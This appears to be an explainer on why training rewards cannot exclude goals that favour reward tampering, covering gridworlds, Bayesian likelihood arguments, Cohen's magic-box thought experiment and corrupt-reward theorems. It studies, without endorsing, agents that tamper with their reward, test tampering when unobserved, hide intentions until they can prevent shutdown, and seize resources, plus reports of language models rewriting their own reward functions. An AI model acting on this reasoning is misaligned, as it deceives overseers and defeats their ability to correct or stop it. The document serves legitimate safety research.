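# Why training rewards cannot rule out goals that favour tampering

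## What is reward tampering?

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent interferes with the process that produces its own reward. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that rates the results, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Designers choose the reward so that a program that earns a lot of it will also do the intended task. Tampering weakens or breaks the link between reward and task, so the program can earn more reward without doing the task.

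### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model divides time into steps. At step $t$ the world is in a *state* $S_t$, and the learner, called the *agent*, picks an *action* $A_t$. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the positions of the dirt and the furniture. For an agent acting in the wider world, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest taking the state to be that of the entire universe.

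A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. An agent that sees only part of the world may need a policy that uses everything it has observed and done so far. A *history* is the full record of one run, $h = (S_1, A_1, S_2, A_2, \ldots, S_m)$. In each state the agent receives a reward $R_t$, and a standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over the run. This model is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

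In textbook reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward that is correct by assumption. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and distinguish the *intended reward*, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the *observed reward*, which the agent actually receives. If $\Theta$ stands for the settings that select one reward function among many, the intended reward at step $t$ is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$ and the observed reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_*$ selects the function the designers want and $\Theta_t$ selects the one in force at that step.

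The two can differ because a physical process produces the observed reward. Sensors collect information about the world, and a program, the *implemented reward function*, turns that information into a number. Often the user can also correct or retrain the program while the agent is operating. For a language model, the program may be a second network trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, an AI judge, or a checker that runs unit tests on code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as imperfect stand-ins for an objective that nobody can measure directly.

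The textbook model also treats the reward as both the signal that trains the agent and the measure designers use to judge how well it is doing. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a paper about a simulator for tampering problems, separates the two. The training signal is part of the agent's world and can be affected by its actions, but the true measure of performance cannot. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced similar test environments, each with a performance score hidden from the agent.

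### Tampering and gaming

An implemented reward function matches the intended one only if the agent has not edited the program that computes the reward or interfered with the feedback that trains that program. Designers often leave these conditions unspoken. Everitt and colleagues define *reward-function tampering* as the agent influencing the implemented reward function by causing one of these conditions to fail. Their "partially real" example is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves in the game. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its own score.

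The definition also covers influencing the people whose feedback determines the reward. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user hooked on addictive games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings rise. The assistant has changed the source of its feedback without touching any code, which is usually called *feedback tampering*.

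*Input tampering* corrupts the information that goes into the reward program without changing the program itself. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving. An agent tampers with its input when it changes the relation between the input and the features that matter to the task, beyond the range the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes its camera image, but this alone is not tampering. The definition refers to task features because an agent can tamper without damaging the sensor. Holding a photograph in front of a camera doesn't break the camera, but the image no longer carries the information the reward program needs.

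In *reward gaming*, the reward program runs as written on untampered inputs, and the flaw is in what it rewards. Boat Race, one of the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, is a small circuit where the designers want the agent to complete laps, but the agent gets reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with a prompt that did not mention laps. In the run they illustrate, the model settled into a loop between two cells, stepping onto one arrow tile and back off. GPT-5-mini did not even earn much reward, averaging 9.43 in observed reward against 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which did complete laps. Its loop is still an example of reward gaming, because the tile gave reward as programmed for something other than progress round the track.

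Kumar and colleagues distinguish gaming from tampering using two assumptions about feedback. Feedback is *accurate* if what the designers supply reflects what they want, and *secure* if it reaches the agent uncorrupted. Gaming exploits a failure of accuracy, while tampering exploits a failure of security. Both could happen in one of their examples, where an AI system manages an economy and its reward combines unemployment, inflation, GDP and other indicators. Any such list will leave out something important, and a system that sacrifices whatever the list omits is gaming the reward. If the system influences the surveys so that reported unemployment falls but real unemployment does not, it is tampering.

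Researchers use the terms for reward tampering inconsistently. "Wireheading" goes back to experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in the 1950s, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through an electrode. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reserves the word for rewriting the source code of the reward function, the closest software analogue to what the rats did, and lists feedback tampering and input tampering separately. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use it for any manipulation of the measurement process, which includes most of what Everitt and colleagues call tampering.

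"Reward hacking" is a broader term still. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) and *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* both use it to cover gaming and tampering. Recent work on language models stretches the term further. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies it both to manipulating the environment in which a test runs and to neglecting qualities that no test measures. So a report that a model "reward hacks" does not by itself establish that the model tampered with anything. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) still draws the distinction under other labels, separating agents that overwrite unit tests or scoring functions from models whose answers meet a checker's flawed criterion for correctness.

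### Why the line depends on labels

Suppose an agent flips a switch and its reward goes up. Whether this is tampering depends on whether the switch is part of the reward process or the rest of the world, which a bare Markov decision process doesn't specify. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition requires someone to mark part of the environment as the implemented reward function and to state the conditions under which that function is supposed to be right.

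A change of notation makes the point sharper. Take an agent that can alter the reward settings $\Theta_t$. Now treat those settings as one more feature of the world, so that the enlarged state is $\tilde S_t = (S_t, \Theta_t)$, and define a new reward function by

$$\tilde R(\tilde S_t) = R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

The agent's behaviour and rewards are all the same as before, but there is now a single function $\tilde R$ that no action can change, and it gives high reward in some states the designers dislike. The behaviour that counted as tampering with the reward function now counts as gaming a badly chosen one. Input tampering also blurs the boundary, since Everitt and colleagues regard it as a special variety of gaming, in which the agent exploits the reward function by giving it corrupted information.

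Researchers disagree about how to classify real cases. In one well-known experiment, a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Africa and Ting cite this as ordinary reward hacking, which exploits a loophole in the reward function, and contrast it with wireheading. Wang and colleagues put "camera-angle hacks" in the same class as reward tampering and rewriting tests. The robot hand's behaviour looks like input tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, although one could argue that the designers should have expected a hand to pass in front of the camera.

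The distinction between gaming and tampering still matters because the remedies differ. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that a better reward model would in principle solve gaming, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward model. Even a perfect reward function doesn't help if the agent can replace it. Africa and Ting conclude that wireheading calls for designs in which agents cannot control their reward signals. Because of the labelling problem, however, we cannot identify tampering from an agent's behaviour without first saying what the reward process is and how it should work.

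### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward-function tampering with a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves from cell to cell. The board contains one diamond and two rocks, and the intended task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area at the top right.

| | Agent | Wall | Goal area | Goal area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | User | | | |
| | | Diamond | Rock | |
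| Rock setting | | | | Rock |
| Diamond setting | | | | |

The agent pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it from an adjacent cell. It can neither push nor cross the wall, but it can walk over the user and over the two tiles on the left, which hold the settings of the implemented reward function. At every time step the observed reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

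Each setting is either $+1$ or $-1$. The run begins with the wrong function, which rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. When the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both settings, to $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. When the agent steps on a setting tile, that setting flips its sign.

The designers require that the agent not walk around the user or visit the setting tiles. Doing either is tampering. An agent that walks around the user keeps a reward function that should have been corrected, and an agent that steps on a setting tile changes the function itself. With the correct settings, the diamond alone in the goal area earns 1 per step. With the uncorrected settings, the two rocks earn 2. With both settings at $+1$, every object in the goal area earns 1. Which of these outcomes an agent pursues depends on how it evaluates its plans, and agents with different designs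 behave differently on this board.

### Objectives that include tampering

Let $U(h)$ be the value of a history $h$ by the designers' lights, for instance the sum of intended rewards along it. A *tampering-extended objective* is a goal that agrees with $U$ on every history without tampering and also assigns high value to some histories with tampering. The name is descriptive; it is not an established term. In the simplest case all tampering histories get the same value:

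$$U'(h) = \begin{cases} U(h) & \text{if } h \text{ contains no tampering,} \\ M & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $M$ is some high number, say one above any total that the agent could reach by doing the task.

Such an objective can be as ordinary as the sum of observed rewards in the gridworld. If the agent neither walks around the user nor touches a setting tile, nothing enters the goal area until the user has corrected the reward function. After that, observed and intended rewards are equal at every step, so the two totals agree. Some runs in which the agent avoids the user have a higher observed total, because the rocks still give reward. The definition still has the labelling problem, because "contains no tampering" has a meaning only once someone has specified which tiles make up the reward function and what the agent may do to them.

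Writing down $U'$ does not show that any agent has it as a goal, or that an agent with some other goal would leave its rewards alone. Whether tampering would serve an agent's goal is a separate question from which goal training gave the agent. Answering the first means assuming a goal and tracing what the agent's actions could bring about, whereas in the second the goal is the unknown. Everitt and colleagues address the first question. They count any agent that optimises a reward signal as a reinforcement-learning agent, and they describe their focus as "outer alignment", which concerns the training process, as opposed to the "inner alignment" of the model that training produces.

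## Why can training rewards not rule out a goal that favours tampering?

Designers normally train an agent where it cannot tamper, or they stop it when it tries. Such training provides plenty of evidence about how to do the task, but none about how valuable a chance to tamper is. More training of the same kind cannot provide that evidence.

### The likelihood argument

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of data. Let $D$ be the training record: all the histories from training, with the rewards the agent received. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the rewards measure the intended objective $U$, and $G'$ the hypothesis that they measure a tampering-extended objective $U'$. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

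$$\frac{P(G' \mid D)}{P(G \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid G')}{P(D \mid G)} \times \frac{P(G')}{P(G)}.$$

The last fraction is the *prior odds*, or how plausible $G'$ was relative to $G$ before training. The *likelihood ratio*, $P(D \mid G')/P(D \mid G)$, measures how well $G'$ predicts the record compared with $G$.

Now suppose that no history in $D$ contains tampering. By definition, $U$ and $U'$ agree on all such histories. A partial run counts as a history, so they imply the same reward at every step. The two hypotheses also make the same predictions about everything else, such as how a rock moves when the agent pushes it. They therefore give $D$ the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds after training equal the odds before it. More data of the same kind won't change the odds, because each new history multiplies them by 1. Noise in the rewards makes no difference, as long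 as the noise is the same under both hypotheses.

Different goals can fit the same training rewards, and sometimes this problem is easy to fix. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known case from a video game, in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin, usually placed at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The training rewards had fitted "collect the coin" and "go to the end" about equally well, and moving the coin around during training would have distinguished the two goals. The corresponding fix for tampering would be to let the agent tamper and see what reward follows. But the agent would have tampered with the process that produces that reward, so the reward would no longer indicate what the designers want.

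The likelihood argument applies to anyone trying to infer from the rewards what they measure, whether the agent or an engineer reading the logs. It does not depend on neural network training amounting to Bayesian inference, and it does not settle whether trained networks pursue reward at all.

### The magic box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) use this ambiguity in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* to predict how a very capable agent would behave. Michael Cohen describes their central thought experiment in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The experiment sets aside the difficulty of measuring what people want by supposing that a magic box already does it. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera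 points at the display, a character-recognition program reads the image, and the agent receives the resulting number as its reward. In Kumar and colleagues' terms, the feedback is perfectly accurate, and only its security is in doubt.

Cohen argues that if we dropped the box and told the agent in words to make the world better, someone would still have to write the program that turns those words and the agent's observations into a choice of actions. He had seen no convincing proposal for such a program, though he doesn't think it impossible. Today's language models act on written instructions, but they learned to do so partly from rewards, which reached them through a physical process. Replacing the box with economic data sent over the internet would not help, because some physical system must still carry the data to the agent.

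An agent in this position has to learn what its rewards depend on, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The reward equals the number on the box under the *distal model*, and the number the camera records under the *proximal model*. "Distal" means far from the agent's own computation and "proximal" means close to it. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, gives the example of an agent rewarded for keeping a room at a certain temperature. Its reward might likewise depend on the room's temperature or on the sensor's reading.

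While nothing comes between the box and the camera, the number on the box's display and the number the camera reads are the same, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The total of the camera's readings is then a tampering-extended objective, because covering the display can raise that total.

The agent can break the tie by experiment. Suppose the box shows 0.8 and the agent holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the display.

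| | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Distal model's prediction | Proximal model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display uncovered | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Paper covers display | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The camera reads the paper and the agent receives 1, which refutes the distal model. No experiment on the box or the paper can refute the camera model instead, because the reward is computed from the camera image. To get a reward that differs from what the camera sees, the agent would have to interfere somewhere after the camera, for instance on the wire that carries the number. This would refute the camera model, but only in favour of a model in which the reward depends on a later step. In the last such model, the reward is whatever number arrives as reward, and nothing the agent observes could count against that. As Cohen and colleagues put it, the agent "can never disambiguate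 the message from the referent".

The experiment refutes a claim about where the observed reward comes from. It does not show that the designers wanted the camera to be shown a high number, and the agent may know that they didn't. The result affects the agent's behaviour only if the agent is trying to maximise the reward it receives.

### From two models to an agent that intervenes

The ambiguity leads to tampering only if several further assumptions hold, and to catastrophe only if still more do. *Threat Model Literature Review* counts seven assumptions in all.

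The argument starts with an agent that must plan over the long term to optimise a goal in an environment it doesn't fully know. A chess program can have the rules of chess built in, but nobody has a program for the real world, so an agent acting there has to learn how its actions affect its rewards. The survey objects that the paper assumes without justification that the agent will aim at reward, when training might have given it some other motive.

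The agent must also be at least as good as a human at working out what its goal might be. Cohen gives the example of an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to guess early on what earns reward in each new game, test its guesses, and use what it has learned in the remaining plays. He grants that a narrow task might need no such reasoning. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) offers some formal support for a weaker claim. It proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. But Cohen's argument requires the agent to model where reward comes from, which a model of how the environment responds to actions need not include.

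Next, the agent must seek knowledge rationally, which means weighing the downsides of an experiment against the value of the answer. Cohen told Hear This Idea that this assumption doesn't have to hold, and that he had designed an agent that violates it. He expects it to hold for agents produced by ordinary progress in reinforcement learning unless someone makes a special effort to avoid it.

Two of the assumptions are that the agent does not start with a very strong bias towards the distal model, and that an experiment to tell the models apart would lose it little reward, whichever model is true. If all the assumptions hold, the agent runs the experiment, finds that the distal model is false, and starts maximising what the camera records.

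The remaining two assumptions are about power. The first is that if nobody can find a theoretical argument that a feat is impossible, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably achieve it. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one, including humanity, in any winnable contest. Together they extend the argument from an agent that shows its camera a piece of paper to one that controls resources on a large scale. Cohen's interviewer suggested that an agent could settle for sealing off its surroundings and showing the camera pieces of paper. Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. An agent that cares only about its reward would still act to cut the chance of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million, since nothing in its goal penalises effort itself. The interviewer also wondered why the agent wouldn't simply overwrite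 its own reward in memory, which seems easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that an agent that did only this would expect people to shut it down the next day.

*Threat Model Literature Review* calls the paper's arguments for catastrophic consequences brief and somewhat weak. The narrower conclusion, that the agent interferes with its reward, does not depend on those arguments. It requires only that the agent can gain and keep control of some part of the reward process.

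### When is a test worth its cost?

A worked example gives a rough estimate of how much reward an agent would give up to run an experiment, and how strong a bias would prevent it. Suppose the agent puts the odds against the proximal model at 100 to 1. Honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per step, and successful tampering earns 1. To test the models, the agent spends one step covering the display instead of working.

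Let $N$ be the number of steps left, counting the test itself. An agent that never tests earns $0.8N$. If the agent tests and the proximal model is true, it gets 1 for the test and 1 for every later step, so $N$ in total. If the distal model is true, the test earns nothing, because the agent did no work in that step, and the agent then goes back to work for $0.8(N-1)$. The test is worth running when

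$$\tfrac{1}{101}N + \tfrac{100}{101}\times 0.8(N-1) > 0.8N, \quad\text{that is, when } N > 400.$$

More generally, if the odds against the proximal model are $K$ to 1, a failed test costs $c$, and successful tampering gains $g$ per step over honest work, the condition is

$$N > K \times \frac{c}{g}.$$

With $K = 100$, $c = 0.8$ and $g = 0.2$, this gives 400 again. Cohen mentions an agent that cares only about its next five rewards and considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other. Such an agent shouldn't test. With the payoffs here, it would have to care about more than four billion steps for a test to be worthwhile.

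The threshold is very sensitive to the payoffs. If honest work earns 0.99 instead of 0.8, tampering can add little reward, and the threshold rises to 9,900 steps. If honest work still earns 0.8 but the agent can run the test while it works, giving up only 0.01 in reward, the threshold falls to 5. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent could usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward, and if he is right, the threshold will usually be much lower. Whether the test is worthwhile depends just as much on the agent's horizon, which is why Cohen and colleagues include a short horizon among the remedies they consider.

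The example assumes that there are only two hypotheses, that one test settles which is true, that the agent knows all the payoffs, and that tampering keeps working once it has worked. Most importantly, it assumes that nobody reacts. Suppose instead that any test carries a probability $q$ that the designers notice and permanently shut the agent down, whichever model is true. With the original payoffs, the test is never worth running if $q$ exceeds about 1 in 405, however many steps remain. The agent considers the distal model a hundred times more likely, so it would nearly always risk all its future reward for nothing. Even fairly unreliable monitoring would therefore strongly deter an agent with these beliefs.

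The deterrent fails if the agent can test tampering unobserved, or if it can wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an agent planning to tamper would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to prevent people from stopping it. The paper also describes how an agent could learn that tampering works without trying it. An AI that understands how its training runs on a computer could notice that a memory location received a high value each time it succeeded. It could then infer that writing to this location would work as well as satisfying a request. The paper compares this to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish and grows into a grizzly that can take the fish from its trainer's hands.

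The paper calls this the uniquely correct way for the AI to generalise, which is compatible with a likelihood ratio of 1. The training rewards still fit both models equally well, but the agent can tell from its knowledge of computers that the proximal model is right about the machinery. That knowledge enters the calculation through the prior odds. If it brings the odds from 100 to 1 against down to even, the threshold in the example falls from 400 steps to 4. However, the proximal model can be right about the machinery without the agent having reward as a goal, and the paper makes its claim about an agent that "takes reward maximization seriously".

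### Adding tampering episodes to the training data

If the problem is that training contains no tampering, the obvious fix is to include some. One of Cohen's interviewers proposed that the designers cover the display themselves a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count.

Cohen imagines a button that the designers press to mark a reward as wrong. If the agent takes the mark at its word and ignores the reward, the marked episodes contain no reward information at all. Any prediction about them is as good as any other, so they refute nothing. It is more informative to give the marked episodes an actual reward of zero. A goal that values all tampering predicts a high reward in those episodes, and the zero refutes it. But the following goal predicts every reward correctly:

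$$U''(h) = \begin{cases} U(h) & \text{if } h \text{ contains no tampering,} \\ 0 & \text{if } h \text{ contains tampering and the mark is present,} \\ M & \text{if } h \text{ contains tampering and the mark is absent.} \end{cases}$$

In the magic-box setting, $U''$ corresponds to a proximal model in which the reward is what the camera sees, except that it is zero while someone presses the button. The table compares $U''$ with the intended goal and with the goal that values all tampering.

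| Goal | Ordinary work | Tampering with mark | Tampering without mark | Fits the training rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | as intended | zero | low | yes |
| Tamper whenever possible | as intended | high | high | no |
| Tamper when the mark is absent | as intended | zero | high | yes |

The training data cover only ordinary work and marked tampering, but the two surviving goals disagree about unmarked tampering. The likelihood ratio between these goals is therefore still 1.

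Hiding the mark from the agent doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there is no visible button, and the designers give zero reward whenever they find that the agent has tampered. Detection then plays the same role as the mark, and "tamper when nobody will find out" fits the data. *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) centres on a broader version of this argument, that a negative reward for lying and stealing looks the same as a negative reward for getting caught. This is because designers can only punish what they detect.

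Suppose opportunities to tamper differ in three yes-or-no respects: whether there is a mark, whether anyone is watching, and whether the method is old or new. A goal can favour or oppose tampering in each of the eight resulting kinds of opportunity, which gives $2^8 = 256$ possible patterns. If the designers cover all four marked kinds in training and give them zero reward, $2^4 = 16$ patterns remain, and only one of them opposes tampering throughout. The training episodes rule out 240 patterns, but they don't constrain what the goal favours in the four unmarked kinds, which include the opportunities the agent will meet on its own.

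A learner need not treat the 16 as equally likely. A person who had seen zero reward in all the marked cases might well conclude that tampering is never rewarded. Byrnes doubts that an AI would generalise this way, and gives the example of a prisoner whom guards have caught and harshly punished after several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the gates open, the prisoner will not wait for the police. He learned from the punishments which escapes fail, but he still wants to be free. However, the example assumes that the wish already exists, while training is supposed to determine what an agent wants. The prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas an agent that had never been rewarded for tampering might have no such wish.

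Byrnes has a better argument, which applies when detection sometimes fails during training. The agent then sometimes tampers unnoticed and gets a high reward. The record is then evidence for the goal that values undetected tampering, so the likelihood ratio is no longer 1. Suppose someone who believes that rewards measure the intended objective gives such a reward a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring by accident. A single undetected success then multiplies the odds for the tampering goal by about a thousand, so odds of 100 to 1 against become 10 to 1 in favour. A training record free of tampering is better than this, because it leaves the odds unchanged.

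The practical evidence is limited but consistent with this argument. Denison and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models trained on a series of exploitable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that retraining the models on better behaviour did not eliminate the tampering.

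### How much depends on the prior

Even when the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses is 1, an agent can favour one because of its prior. Past observations fit "objects fall" and "objects fall until the year 2100" equally well, but we give the second a tiny prior probability because its exception adds complexity and explains nothing. If an agent treats tampering goals in the same way, it does no harm that rewards cannot refute them. This seems to me the best objection to this line of argument, and Cohen accepts it in at least one case.

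For an agent that has only ever played chess, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler explanation than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game, and I get reward when the computer records a win". Cohen told Hear This Idea that the difference in simplicity is so large that a rational agent would spend no time on the second explanation, the proximal model. The agent would also struggle to test that model, since it can affect the outside world only by moving chess pieces.

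The 400-step example can be extended to show how large a difference in simplicity is needed to stop an agent from running the test. A common way to make simplicity precise is to give a hypothesis that takes $L$ bits to describe a prior probability proportional to $2^{-L}$, so that each extra bit halves it. Take an agent that acts once a second for a year, which is about 31.5 million steps. With the earlier payoffs and no risk of detection, it would run the test unless the odds against the proximal model exceeded roughly 7.9 million to 1. Odds of 100 to 1 would not stop it. But if the proximal model takes 23 more bits to describe than its rival, the odds against it are about 8.4 million to 1, which is enough. A chess program would need vastly more than 23 extra bits to describe Earth and its computers, so it never tests.

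An agent that works in the real world, by contrast, needs to understand cameras, computers and people to do its job, so it already has most of the description that the proximal model requires. The proximal model adds only a pointer to one part of the world rather than another, and it isn't clear that "the number the camera sees" takes even one bit more to specify than "the number on the box". Cohen therefore needs to assume only that simplicity does not count overwhelmingly against the proximal model.

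Whether a simplicity prior counts against a rival goal also depends on the form that goal takes. The objective $U'$ copies the intended goal and adds a clause about tampering, so it is always longer than the intended goal, and the prior always counts against it, just as it does against the rule that expires in 2100. The proximal model describes the source of reward independently of the intended goal, and happens to agree with the distal model as long as nobody tampers. If the intended goal is hard to describe, as "make the world good" surely is, the proximal description may well be shorter.

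Training on many different tasks could also favour a goal of getting reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* observes that a single goal that applies in all contexts is in a sense simple, and that training may favour it because it gets reinforced in more circumstances. "Get a high reward" is such a goal, and it is simpler than a separate intended goal for each of a thousand tasks. But "do what the user asked" also covers a thousand tasks, so variety favours the reward goal only where the designers' intentions cannot be summarised as simply.

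Simplicity seems more useful as an argument against goals with exceptions. Redwood Research suggests that extra reasoning might atrophy if it is never needed in training. That suggestion concerns AIs that pursue reward only as a means to a hidden long-term goal, but it seems to apply to an exception for unmarked tampering too. Byrnes is unconvinced by appeals to simplicity. He notes that the game-playing program MuZero can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue, so a more advanced agent can surely learn that breaking rules is bad except when nobody will notice. But MuZero met blue ghosts in training and got points for touching them. Byrnes concedes that priors could break a tie if there were no evidence at all, but he argues that the agent will have seen sneaky rule-breaking succeed. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether any tampering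 went unnoticed in training.

This makes marked tampering episodes more useful than one would conclude from the likelihood argument alone. They refute the plain proximal model, so the surviving version needs an extra condition about the button. Cohen suggests that designers might add such conditions until the agent no longer considers the proximal model at all, and says he would like to see people work out whether this is reasonable. If the condition added 20 bits to the model's description, the threshold in the original example would rise from 400 steps to about 420 million. However, an agent familiar with its own training setup may already have a concept for "the designers are running one of their tests", and a condition it can state in one familiar concept adds very few bits.

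## What has been proved about learning from corrupt rewards?

The likelihood argument concerned agents that had never tampered, or had tampered only under supervision. Several theorems show that even an agent that could try everything, for as long as it liked, could not work out which rewards to trust from the rewards alone. Their proofs also indicate which extra assumptions would help.

### The corrupt-reward model

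Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extend the Markov decision process to allow for wrong rewards. Their *corrupt-reward Markov decision process* has finitely many states and actions, and its rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each state $s$ has an intended reward $\dot R(s)$, which they call the true reward. A *corruption function* $C_s$, which can differ from state to state, turns the intended reward into the observed one:

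$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

Where nothing is wrong, $C_s$ leaves the number unchanged. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then always reads 1, so $C_s$ turns every number into 1 in that state. The model represents sensor faults, badly chosen reward functions and deliberate tampering in the same way, as states where the two rewards differ, so the results don't depend on where we draw the line between gaming and tampering.

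The agent always knows its current state and the reward it observes there, but it never sees the intended reward. It also doesn't know which world it is in, only that the world belongs to some class $\mathcal M$. Worlds in the class can differ in their intended rewards, their corruption functions, and how actions change the state.

*Regret* measures how much intended reward an agent loses through not knowing its world. Let $G_t(\mu, \pi)$ be the total intended reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over $t$ steps in world $\mu$. Its regret there is

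$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu, \pi) = \max_{\pi'} G_t(\mu, \pi') - G_t(\mu, \pi),$$

the shortfall relative to the best policy for that world. A policy's *worst-case regret* is its regret in whichever world of the class is worst for it.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the class contains every possible intended reward function and every possible corruption function, then every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

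The proof pairs each world $\mu$ with a mirror world $\mu^-$, in which actions have the same effects but an intended reward of $r$ becomes $1 - r$. The mirror world's corruption function first undoes this change and then does whatever the original did, so $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$. The observed reward in every state is therefore the same in both worlds:

$$C^-_s(1 - \dot R(s)) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

A policy chooses its actions from what the agent has observed, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. The two intended rewards add up to 1 at each step, so a policy that collects a total of $G$ in $\mu$ collects $t - G$ in the mirror world.

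Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can reach in $\mu$. The worst policy for $\mu$ is the best one for the mirror world, where it collects $t - m$. The regrets of our policy are then

$$M - G \ \text{ in } \mu, \qquad (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m \ \text{ in } \mu^-.$$

These add up to $M - m$, whatever $G$ is, so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more. In the world where the gap $M - m$ is largest, it equals the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy, which proves the theorem.

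Suppose the house robot has 100 steps to divide between standing in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, and baking cakes, where it observes 0. The readings are either right or exactly reversed. If the robot spends $k$ steps in the shower, its regret is $100 - k$ if the readings are right and $k$ if they are reversed. Dividing its time equally gives the lowest possible worst-case regret, 50, and the robot can do that without looking at its rewards.

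With more states, the worst-case regret is higher than the theorem's factor of one half suggests. Suppose the robot can move freely between ten states that all give the same observed reward. In one possible world, the state it visits least has an intended reward of 1 and the others have 0. The robot spends at most a tenth of its time in that state, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 0.9 per step.

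As in the magic-box case, the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1. The magic-box agent could learn something by covering the display, but this agent may already have visited every state, including the corrupt ones, and exploring further would not help. The theorem is this strong because the class of worlds it covers includes very implausible ones, such as one where the designers want the exact opposite of everything they reward. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has effectively no connection to the intended one. The theorem limits what an agent can guarantee, but an agent that gives that mirror world a probability of one in a million can still expect to do well.

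### Rewards as evidence in easy environments

Everitt and colleagues try to exclude the implausible worlds with assumptions that are generous to the agent. Some states are *safe*, meaning that their rewards are certain to be correct, and at most $q$ of the remaining *risky* states have corrupt rewards. The agent can reach any state from any other and stay in any state as long as it likes. Good states are also common, in that for any level $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have an intended reward below $\delta$. At least half of the risky states therefore have an intended reward of 1/2 or more.

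Their Theorem 16 concerns two agents. One maximises observed reward. The other is a Bayesian agent that maximises expected *intended* reward and uses the observed rewards only as evidence about it. For any number $n \ge 2$ of risky states, Everitt and colleagues construct a class of worlds that meets all the assumptions, with at most two corrupt states, in which both agents have a long-run worst-case regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step. With ten risky states this is 0.9, the highest regret possible, because rewards in the construction run from 0.1 to 1.

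The following pair of worlds shows how this happens.

| Risky state | Observed reward | Intended reward, world A | Intended reward, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 to 9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | as observed | as observed |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

After visiting every state, the Bayesian agent settles in the one with the highest expected intended reward. If it mostly trusts its readings, that is state 10. In world B it then earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1. An agent that distrusts perfect scores might settle in state 9 instead, but the class also contains a world where state 9 is worth 0.1 and state 1 is worth 1. Whichever state the agent settles in, that state is the worst choice in some world with the same observed rewards.

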